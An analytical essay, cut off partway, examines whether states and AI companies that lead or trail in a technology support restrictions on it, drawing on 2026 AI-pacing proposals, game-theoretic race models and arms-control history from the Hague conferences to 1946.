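# How Relative Capability Shapes Which States and Companies Support Restrictions on New Technology

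## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

States and companies that compete in a new technology sometimes propose restricting it, for example by banning a weapon, capping how many each side may own, or slowing the development of a product. A common claim is that an actor's position relative to its competitors determines whether it supports such a proposal. On this view, restrictions threaten the leaders' advantage, so the leaders oppose them and those behind support them.

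In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development. In November Russia and the United States blocked treaty negotiations in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The companies' appeal seems to contradict the claim and the refusal in Geneva seems to fit it, but both readings depend on who was ahead, which is hard to establish.

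### Who is ahead

A leader is the state or company that is currently most capable in the technology at issue. A follower is behind the leader but able to compete for the lead, and a non-contender has no realistic prospect of doing so. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower, which analysts measure in performance, numbers or months.

By this definition, at most one of the two states that blocked the Geneva talks can have been the leader. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) called both "major arms producers", but that refers to arms in general, and a country can build many tanks without leading in autonomous weapons. If the United States leads, Russia is a follower that refused a limit, contrary to the claim's prediction.

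The companies' appeal also looks different on closer examination. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, observed that Anthropic was winning the race. If so, the other three men represented followers, which the claim predicts will support limits, and only Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with it. If we compare countries instead of companies, all four men belong to the leading side and China is the follower.

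Non-contenders distort the evidence in another way. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against. Most of the 130 were probably never going to lead in such weapons. They would give up little under a ban, and it might spare them an attack. This count mostly compares leaders with everyone else, whereas a fair test of the claim has to compare leaders with followers.

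The word "ahead" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to present stock, rate of progress or expected future rank. Suppose country A has 100 missiles and adds 5 a year, while country B has 60 and adds 15. A is ahead in stock and B in rate. They will be level at 120 after four years, and A expects to be second from then on. A's government might refuse a freeze if it looks only at current stockpiles, but push hard for one if it looks five years out.

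*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a similar case in the Nixon administration, before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would produce a far better system than any the Soviet Union could build, and early in 1969 they wanted a dozen sites. Congress nearly refused to pay for the first phase. By the autumn both men had concluded that Congress would not fund the rest soon, and they began to push for a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised. In the summer of 1970, when senators seemed more likely to pay for more sites, the two men regained interest in a larger deployment. Their support for a limit changed with their forecast of which country would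 deploy more, while their view of the American technical lead stayed the same.

This ambiguity is greater for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If he is right, one company's lead of some months over another is a poor guide to which will be ahead a year later.

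### Kinds of restriction

A leader's potential losses also depend on what the restriction forbids. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) sorts agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply: access to the underlying technology, development, possession, quantity, and use in war. The list should also include limits on testing and on the pace of development.

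| Kind of restriction | Example | Likely effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 1899 declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons | Keeps its stock, and can resume use if the ban collapses |
| Ban on possession | Treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions | Loses its stock |
| Ban on testing | ABM Treaty's ban on testing "exotic" missile defences | Gains if it has already finished its tests, loses if it was about to start |
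| Numerical cap | 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Depends on the ratio |
| Transfer control | Australia Group's controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | Keeps followers from buying what it has |
| Limit on pace | Amodei's proposal for frontier AI | Depends on whether followers slow down too |

Several of these can take the form of a moratorium, an agreed halt for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The balloon declaration was a five-year moratorium. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his proposal is not a moratorium.

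The most important distinction for the claim is between lead-preserving and lead-erasing limits, which does not follow the table's categories. A lead-preserving limit keeps the actors in the same order as when the limit began. A lead-erasing limit removes the leader's advantage or gives the follower time to catch up. In the missile example, a freeze at present numbers preserves A's lead of 100 to 60, while an equal ceiling of 60 erases it. A halt in construction that A observes and B ignores also erases the lead, because B catches up in two years and eight months.

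The same agreement can preserve a state's lead in one respect and weaken it in another. The Washington treaty allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. But the Americans also agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which Maurer argues gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. Whether the treaty preserved the American lead therefore depends on which region is considered.

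The effect of a limit on pace depends on the size of the gap. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led their Chinese rivals; past that point, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were nine months (an invented figure), delaying the Americans by six months would narrow the gap but keep them ahead, while delaying them by twelve would put the Chinese ahead. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable and paired international coordination with continued export controls on China. The proposal is at least designed to preserve the American lead, which makes it a much weaker counterexample. It also doesn't settle whether Amodei was sincere, because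 a worried leader and a calculating one could both have written it.

### Four rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that leaders in a technology resist restrictions on it. If this is correct, a leader should decline to join a restriction, and do so more firmly the wider its lead. Proposals should come from followers, and an actor that gains or loses the lead should change sides. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, found that the states with the heaviest investments in landmines and cluster munitions, particularly the United States, Russia and China, have been especially resistant to bans on them. This pattern supports the prediction, but a state invests in mines because it expects to need them, and it would have that reason to refuse a ban even if other states had better mines.

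Maurer's history supports a different expectation, that leading states back limits that preserve their lead. He calls this arms control for "advantage", as distinct from disarmament or stability. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement with the Soviets could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". On this view, a leading state will support one draft treaty and refuse another on the same weapon, depending on how each would affect the ranking, and states that are behind will do the reverse. Watts agrees about the motive, writing that states that owe their power to existing technology have often tried to use law against whatever might displace them, though few if any of these efforts worked. If so, there should be more proposals of this kind than lasting treaties.

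This prediction is harder to test than the plain one, because almost any limit that a leader supported can look lead-preserving in hindsight. An analyst therefore has to classify the limit from its terms, and from what the parties knew at the time, before looking at who supported it.

Relative capability may matter little to whether states support restrictions. Watts considers effectiveness the most important factor in whether states will regulate a weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived "horribleness". If they are right, leaders and followers should mostly take the same position, keeping weapons that work and giving up those that are useless or repugnant. The balloon declaration offers some support for this view. France, Germany, Japan and Russia all joined it in 1899, but none of them ratified the 1907 renewal, even though their prospects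 in the air differed. Watts attributes this to the value of any new means of reaching the enemy.

Usefulness and norms are separate explanations, though they lead to the same prediction about rank. Their predictions differ for weapons that are both effective and abhorrent. Scharre and Lamberth note that chemical weapons would at least force an enemy to fight in masks and protective suits. Most states have still refrained from using them, which suggests that norms or the fear of reprisal have some influence. Yet the states that have nuclear weapons keep them, even though these weapons are worse by any humane measure.

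The remaining candidate explanation is verification, the ability of parties to check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to agreement, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. If verification is decisive, rivals should reach agreement where they can check on each other safely, whichever is ahead, and fail where they cannot, even when both want the limit. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements fit this prediction, since each side could monitor the other with its own satellites and other means of observation.

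A leader's refusal to ban a useful weapon in a field where inspection is difficult fits all four predictions. Autonomous weapons may well be such a case, because armies already want them and Scharre and Lamberth expect any agreement on military AI to be hard to verify. An American refusal in Geneva is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. Better evidence comes from how a leader responds when a limit on a weapon it values would preserve its lead, or from a follower that refuses to ban something useful. The best evidence comes from an actor whose rank changes while the weapon and the means of inspection stay the same, but there are few such cases in history.

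### Problems with the record

Support can mean a speech, a vote, a signature or compliance, and an actor can give one without the others. It can praise a limit and then decline to accept it. It can also defect, which means joining a restriction and then breaking or leaving it, as Germany and Japan did when they cheated on the naval limits of the interwar years. States can also show restraint without signing anything. Scharre and Lamberth cite the superpowers' decision not to pursue anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which no formal agreement required. They call arms control successful only when it restrains what states do, and they quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban would hardly count as a success if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not.

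Votes can mislead even about what governments think. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for the Geneva talks, decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. If one government objects, another that also wants the talks to fail can stay silent, and the record will understate the opposition.

The companies' appeal in September consisted only of words. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed that carrying out the agreement would be much harder than reaching it. According to Amodei's November essay, Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have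 access similar to that of employees. This is action, so it deserves more weight than an essay, but giving evaluators access does not in itself slow development.

A list of attempted bans leaves out the weapons that nobody tried to ban. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, found that campaigners had left alone at least as many comparable weapons as they had managed to ban since the early 1990s. One of her examples was autonomous weapons, so a list of attempted bans compiled at that time would have omitted the case that now dominates the subject. Scharre and Lamberth's list also consists of attempts, which suits their question of why some attempts succeed but makes it a poor sample for asking how often leaders get in the way. If campaigners and diplomats avoid proposals that a leader is sure to reject, the remaining cases will make leaders look more accommodating than they are.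 Carpenter, however, attributes the gaps to the choices of a few well-connected organisations at the centre of each campaign network. If she is right, the absence of a campaign against a weapon does not prove that a leader stood in the way.

Finally, a leader may back a ban that it knows will fail. If a rival is certain to refuse, the leader gives up nothing by supporting the ban and earns some goodwill. Outsiders can't distinguish this from sincere support without private papers. Historians can read what Kissinger told Nixon and trace how Laird and Packard changed their minds, but Maurer notes that little comparable material exists for the Soviet side. The best-documented leader in the Cold War cases is therefore nearly always the United States. For the AI companies in 2026, the evidence is mostly what they have chosen to publish.

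## What game models predict for leaders and followers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's best response is the option that leaves it best off, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the players. Two companies may both wish that neither skipped safety tests, but if a company that tests alone loses the market, both skipping tests is an equilibrium.

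*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began this kind of work on AI. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one that is 1 point ahead accepts none.

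In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. This is in tension with the claim that leaders resist restraint, though the model doesn't include a treaty to join or refuse.

### A pause between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two rival states could both choose a moratorium out of self-interest. The states compete to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Each state can race or pause, and the better choice depends on five quantities.

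| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between leader and follower | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage, or how much worse it is to lose than to win | 0 to 1, where 1 is winner-takes-all |
| C | Cost of a superintelligence that escapes control | 0 upwards, and it may exceed 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build one | Above 0; a higher value gives luck a larger part |
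| s | Safety level | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for racing |

A state that wins safely receives 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner receives 1 − W. If the winner loses control of its system, both states receive −C. The winner keeps control with probability s. Roussel and colleagues use surveys of AI researchers to set s at 0.85, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) and otherwise loses. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. A pausing state can still win, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt.

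Suppose the follower is pausing. The leader's best response is to pause as well if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1.

The follower's condition is the same, except that the leader's P(win) replaces P(lose). Because the leader is more likely to win than to lose, the follower will always need to expect a worse catastrophe than the leader would before it pauses.

Against a rival that races, the leader pauses only if

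C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1,

and again the follower's condition has P(win) instead.

Roussel and colleagues combine these conditions into four outcomes. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The leader does not race while the follower pauses in any of the cases they plot, although the common claim would lead us to expect that outcome.

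### Why the leader gives way first

For example, in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with s = 0.85, σ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 73.1 per cent of the time if both sides behave alike. B is 0.75, so 1 − e^(−B) is about 0.528, and W/(1 − s) is 6.67. The leader's threshold is 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.269 − 1, or about −0.05. The follower's is 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.731 − 1, or about 1.57.

C cannot be negative, so the leader pauses even if a catastrophe would be no worse than defeat, provided the follower pauses too. Racing would raise the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 85 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins would end in catastrophe. Its chance of winning safely would therefore be 72.4 per cent, slightly lower than if it paused. The follower has more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent, or to 37 per cent if only safe wins count. It pauses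 only if C is at least 1.57, meaning that catastrophe is at least 1.57 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. When the two sides are equally capable, the threshold for each is about 0.76.

If its rival races, the leader pauses only when C is above 0.70, and the follower only when C is above 3.63. At this gap, therefore, both states race if C is below 0.70, only the leader pauses if C is between 0.70 and 1.57, and both pause if C is above 1.57. When the two states are level, the same formulas predict that both race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

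The follower's threshold is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Halving the uncertainty to σ = 0.1 raises it from 1.57 to 3.56, and reducing the winner's advantage to W = 0.7 lowers it to 0.80. Cutting the assumed risk of racing from 15 per cent to 2 per cent raises the follower's threshold only to 2.48, and the leader's is then 0.28. The effect is limited because the model makes the speed gained from racing proportional to the safety given up, so a state that takes a small risk also gets only a small advantage. If real developers can gain a lot of speed by taking a little risk, both thresholds would be higher.

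All these numbers are small if the catastrophe is human extinction. A government that believed the risk of extinction was 15 per cent would probably put C far above 3.63, and would then pause regardless of its rank or its rival's choice. Rank affects the decision only for governments that think the catastrophe would be just a few times as bad as defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the catastrophe as severe, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether a government's C is nearer 0.5 or 50.

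### If the pause erases the lead

The leader's willingness to pause depends on the model's assumption that a mutual pause preserves its lead, leaving it with the same 73 per cent chance of winning as in a mutual race. A real pause might not preserve the lead, because the follower could use the time to copy published methods, hire the leader's engineers or build data centres. Even if the capability gap stays fixed, growth in compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) lets a party that cheats reach the frontier sooner, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out.

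Roussel and colleagues do not treat this case, but their model extends to it. Let P′ be a state's chance of winning under a mutual pause, and P^R its chance if it races while the other pauses. Pausing is then the best response if

P′W ≥ P^R[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)].

When P′ equals the original chance of winning, this reduces to the published threshold. Now suppose the pause evens the odds, so that P′ is 0.5 for both sides, while a leader that stays out and races keeps its lead. P^R is 0.852 for the leader and 0.438 for the follower. The leader's threshold rises from −0.05 to about 1.75, and the follower's falls to about −1.95, so the follower now pauses whatever the cost of catastrophe.

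| Gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.2, s = 0.85 | Leader pauses if C is at least | Follower pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses, lead preserved | −0.05 | 1.57 |
| Rival races | 0.70 | 3.63 |
| Rival pauses, odds evened out (extension) | 1.75 | −1.95 |

The two states have changed places, which can happen before they are fully equal. The leader stops being willing to pause at any cost once the pause lowers its chance of winning below 72.4 per cent. The order of the thresholds reverses at about 66 per cent, where both are close to 0.5. A leader with a 73 per cent chance of winning that expects a pause to lower that chance by seven points is therefore already as hard to persuade as its follower.

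The thresholds describe whether a state would keep to a pause that it could break. A state may support a pause even if it would later break it, because the alternative may be a race by both sides. If inspectors could make a pause binding, both states in the original model would prefer it to a mutual race at any value of C, since each would keep its chance of winning and avoid the risk. A follower could thus sincerely propose a treaty that preserves the leader's lead and still be more likely than the leader to defect. If the binding pause instead gave both states equal odds of winning, the follower would still want it at any value of C, but the leader would want it only if C were above about 0.81.

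The extension assumes much of its conclusion, since an actor will naturally dislike a rule that hands part of its chances to a rival. It does add a sense of scale, because at these settings a leader gives up its lead voluntarily if it thinks the catastrophe is about twice as bad as defeat. The simple prediction that leaders resist restrictions holds in the model for limits that erase their lead but fails for limits that preserve it, as Maurer's account of arms control for "advantage" would suggest.

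### When racing persists

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. They wrote the paper in response to Amodei's proposal and the support it drew from his rivals.

In the model, safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the fastest rate at which a firm can advance its capability. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the most capable system exceeds what safety research can handle, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as that gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

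Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the follower races and the leader holds back. The leader may keep advancing for a while, but it then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety research. In effect, the leader accepts a limit that erases its lead, without a treaty, at levels of risk where the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model might refuse one. The results differ because a firm that loses its lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model still has a business, and its profits keep growing as both firms advance. In a winner-takes-all contest, losing the lead reduces a firm's chance of winning from likely to even.

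Whether restraint or racing prevails depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety boundary the same value it actually has. The two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed. Below the lower cut-off, neither firm can be relied on to hold back permanently, because either does better by racing. Above the upper one, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in all circumstances. Between them, both restraint and racing are possible, and the outcome is whichever the firms expect. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so expectations decide the outcome over a wider range of risks when a rival's progress does more harm.

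Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical case from the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts slightly ahead, exactly at the limit of what is safe. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, slowing down brings lasting safety. If the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. Slowing down therefore reduces the leader's earnings by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximising leader racing, even though both firms would be better off if they both slowed down.

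Racing can also persist when capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, because waiting for the research to catch up would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain too. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a period L until it releases a product, it can cheat and build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone reacts. At moderate risk, restraint lasts only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies would shorten this delay, which gives Anthropic's decision to admit such evaluators strategic value. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and with imperfect monitoring the result is a war of attrition in which each holds out,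 hoping the other will quit first.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not restrain anyone once a race is under way. Tan reasons that a disaster would harm both players whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with deploying second. Making the catastrophe worse only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in that model choose before the race begins.

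The predictions depend mainly on whether one player's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In the worked example above, a leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 56 per cent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. In Tan's model, restraint makes a player no safer, because a player that waits either loses to a rival or suffers a disaster the rival causes. Tan's assumption seems more plausible for a leader a few weeks ahead of a determined rival than for one with a long lead. This suggests that how much a leader can hold back depends on the size of its lead as well as on the danger.

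### The size of the gap and what each side knows

The models give conflicting predictions about followers that are far behind. In the worked example, widening the gap raises the follower's threshold towards about 2.52, so a follower with almost no chance of winning is the hardest to restrain. This looks like an artefact of the model. The follower runs the 15 per cent risk only if it wins, and racing roughly doubles even a tiny chance of winning, so such a follower loses nothing by racing.

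In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) assume instead that the danger comes from the attempt to win. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Any deployment before a state has mastered the technology may cause a disaster that harms both. A hostile follower with a fairly effective technology gambles on early deployment because cutting corners is its only way to win. A follower does not gamble if it is too far behind to have much chance or if it could live with its rival's victory.

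In that last case, the danger falls if the follower catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands better. With moderate hostility or a weak follower, catching up increases the danger. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how far behind, in months or missiles, a follower is when it turns reckless. But it suggests that followers that have given up behave much like non-contenders, so their support for a ban is little evidence of what a follower still in the race would do.

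Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk by leading states to deploy versions they otherwise would not. In one of their examples, with fairly low hostility, a follower holds back if its most powerful version carries a disaster risk of 18 per cent per attempt. If that risk falls below about 17 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage.

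These predictions assume that each side knows how its capability compares with its rival's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies what states know about their own and their rival's capabilities. In its model, a state that knows only its own capability is more careful the more capable it is. When capabilities are public, a capable leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind and takes more care if its rival is far behind. On balance, public knowledge makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

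Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States led in numbers but had been acting as a follower. The case fits a model of safety only loosely, because the Americans were adding missiles and not obviously skimping on precautions. But it shows that historians testing the claim about restrictions may confuse leaders with followers if they rank states by what they had instead of by what they thought they and their rivals had.

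At the other extreme, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb, but they could see how far behind they were. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which a follower agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race. The bargain gives the leader an option besides racing or pausing, because it can keep its lead in exchange for sharing other discoveries.

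### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a one in five chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, which the pair split if they were level. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of losing everything earned in the task if they won, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

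The results did not support either of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their risk tolerance did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was imitation. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

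They also report that players who were behind took more risks and players who were ahead took fewer. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the full analysis, which accounts for each participant's first move, the effect of position has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Leaving out only the first move raises it to 0.113. Both figures apply to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. If a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates are reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more inclined to take another risk. Because this exploratory result is so sensitive to the analysis and the previous round's choices, it needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

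Even a firm result would address only part of the question. The risk in the game fell on the player who took it, whereas the models concern disasters that both sides share. More importantly, the experiment measured risk-taking, not support for rules, because players could not propose, accept or refuse a limit. A player who cuts corners to catch up might still vote to make Safe compulsory for both, just as the follower in the worked example races without a rule but prefers a binding pause to a mutual race. A closer test would let each pair vote on such a rule halfway through the race, with some pairs keeping their positions and others restarting level.

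## Followers who proposed bans and leaders who refused them

Unlike the players in that experiment, governments can propose, accept or refuse limits on a race they are already in. In five sets of negotiations since 1899, the state that was behind seems to have proposed a ban and the state that was ahead to have refused it. Some of these cases look different if we rank states by the weapons they expected to have instead of the weapons they had. In two cases, the leader also proposed its own ban.

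### The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907

In August 1898 Count Muravyov, the Russian foreign minister, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted a conference to stop the growth of armaments. Russia then proposed a programme, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, that called on states not to enlarge their forces or military budgets, or introduce new firearms or more powerful gunpowder, for a fixed term. Twenty-six states sent delegates to The Hague the following May.

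One of Russia's worries was quick-firing artillery, a new kind of field gun that absorbed its own recoil, so the crew did not have to aim again after each shot. According to Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired such guns, and the Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested a bargain with Austria to avoid or postpone the cost of matching them. Military spending already took about 4.4 per cent of Russia's net national product. However, Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, a 1999 lecture, describes Austria as still re-equipping. Sergei Witte, then finance minister, later recalled that neither Austria nor Russia had started, and that both were behind Germany and France.

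Kuropatkin's idea makes little sense if Austria had already finished replacing its guns, because a halt would have left Russia with the older ones. If Austria was partway through or had not begun, Russia was roughly level with it but expected to become a follower because it was short of money.

Witte thought a private offer to Austria would backfire because the Austrians would conclude either that Russia was nearly bankrupt and should be forced to spend, or that it was saving money to attack them. He suggested appealing to all the powers instead. Witte told this story years later and in a way that flattered him, so the details are doubtful. But his objection applies to any follower that asks for a halt, because asking reveals that it is struggling to keep up and so gives the leader more reason to press on.

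The German emperor, Wilhelm II, dismissed Russia's proposal as an attempt to relieve a drain on its resources that kept it from matching its rivals, according to Hucker's *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (2015). Britain had the strongest navy, and its War Office wanted the delegates to be sure that the conference was not a ruse to weaken the fleet so that other European powers could combine against it. The War Office also argued that better weapons shortened wars, counting 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and 21 so far in the nineteenth. At the conference, Best writes, the German delegates answered complaints about cost by saying that their country could afford both arms and social welfare. The conference agreed only on a resolution calling limits on military budgets "extremely desirable".

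The conference also voted on three weapons, including expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and cause larger wounds. Britain was their main user. Its factories made several types for colonial wars, including one named after the Dum-Dum arsenal at Calcutta, and its delegates argued that the ordinary bullet of the new Lee-Enfield rifle did not reliably stop an attacker. Only the United States sided with Britain against a ban. A parliamentary question that June, recorded in Hansard, referred to "only two dissentients".

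Britain's refusal fits the claim only loosely. Expanding bullets were easy to make, so other armies could have acquired them quickly, and Britain was ahead more in using them than in being able to make them. The other delegations gave up little by voting for the ban, and Best adds that many of them enjoyed embarrassing the British. Britain joined the ban in August 1907, according to the British Foreign Office's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907).

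In 1899, the United States cast the only vote against a ban on shells that spread poison gas. No army had a useful gas shell at the time, so the Americans were not protecting an existing lead. Their government's stated objection was that a ban might restrain "the inventive genius of our people". *The Two Hague Conferences*, a history published in 1908, quotes the diary of Andrew White, who led the American delegation. White disliked the vote, but felt that a layman could not overrule the naval and military experts.

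Neither present nor expected rank explains the votes of 1899, unless Germany failed to foresee what its chemists could do. The American objection concerned future inventions, which suggests that expected rank mattered, but Germany accepted the ban even though it had the world's strongest chemical industry and therefore the best prospects in gas warfare. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the declaration did not forbid because it covered only projectiles.

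The ban on dropping projectiles from balloons lasted five years and expired in September 1905. Best writes that the military experts insisted on a short term while new methods of flight were emerging. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France and Germany had working military airships. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907) attributes the greater caution of many states, especially the great powers, to this progress in flight.

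France and Germany stayed out of the renewed ban, as the claim predicts for leaders. But Italy, Japan and Russia, which were behind them, also stayed out, and Austria-Hungary signed without ratifying. The only great powers to ratify were Britain and the United States, both in November 1909, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907). Britain had declined the original ban in 1899. Its first army airship flew only in September 1907, and it relied on the sea for defence, which aircraft could cross. Its later support for the ban therefore fits the claim, though its geography alone might explain it.

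Russia left its general arms freeze out of the programme it drew up for the 1907 conference, which *The Two Hague Conferences* finds unsurprising after the proposal's rejection in 1899. Russia had also lost most of its fleet in the 1904–05 war against Japan, so a freeze that would have kept it from falling behind in 1899 would have stopped it from rebuilding in 1907. A follower may therefore want a freeze before its rival pulls ahead and oppose the same freeze afterwards.

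### Atomic weapons in 1946

The capability gap was unusually clear in 1946. The United States had about nine atomic bombs by the middle of the year, while the Soviet Union had none and did not test one until August 1949. American officials disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, but the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three or four.

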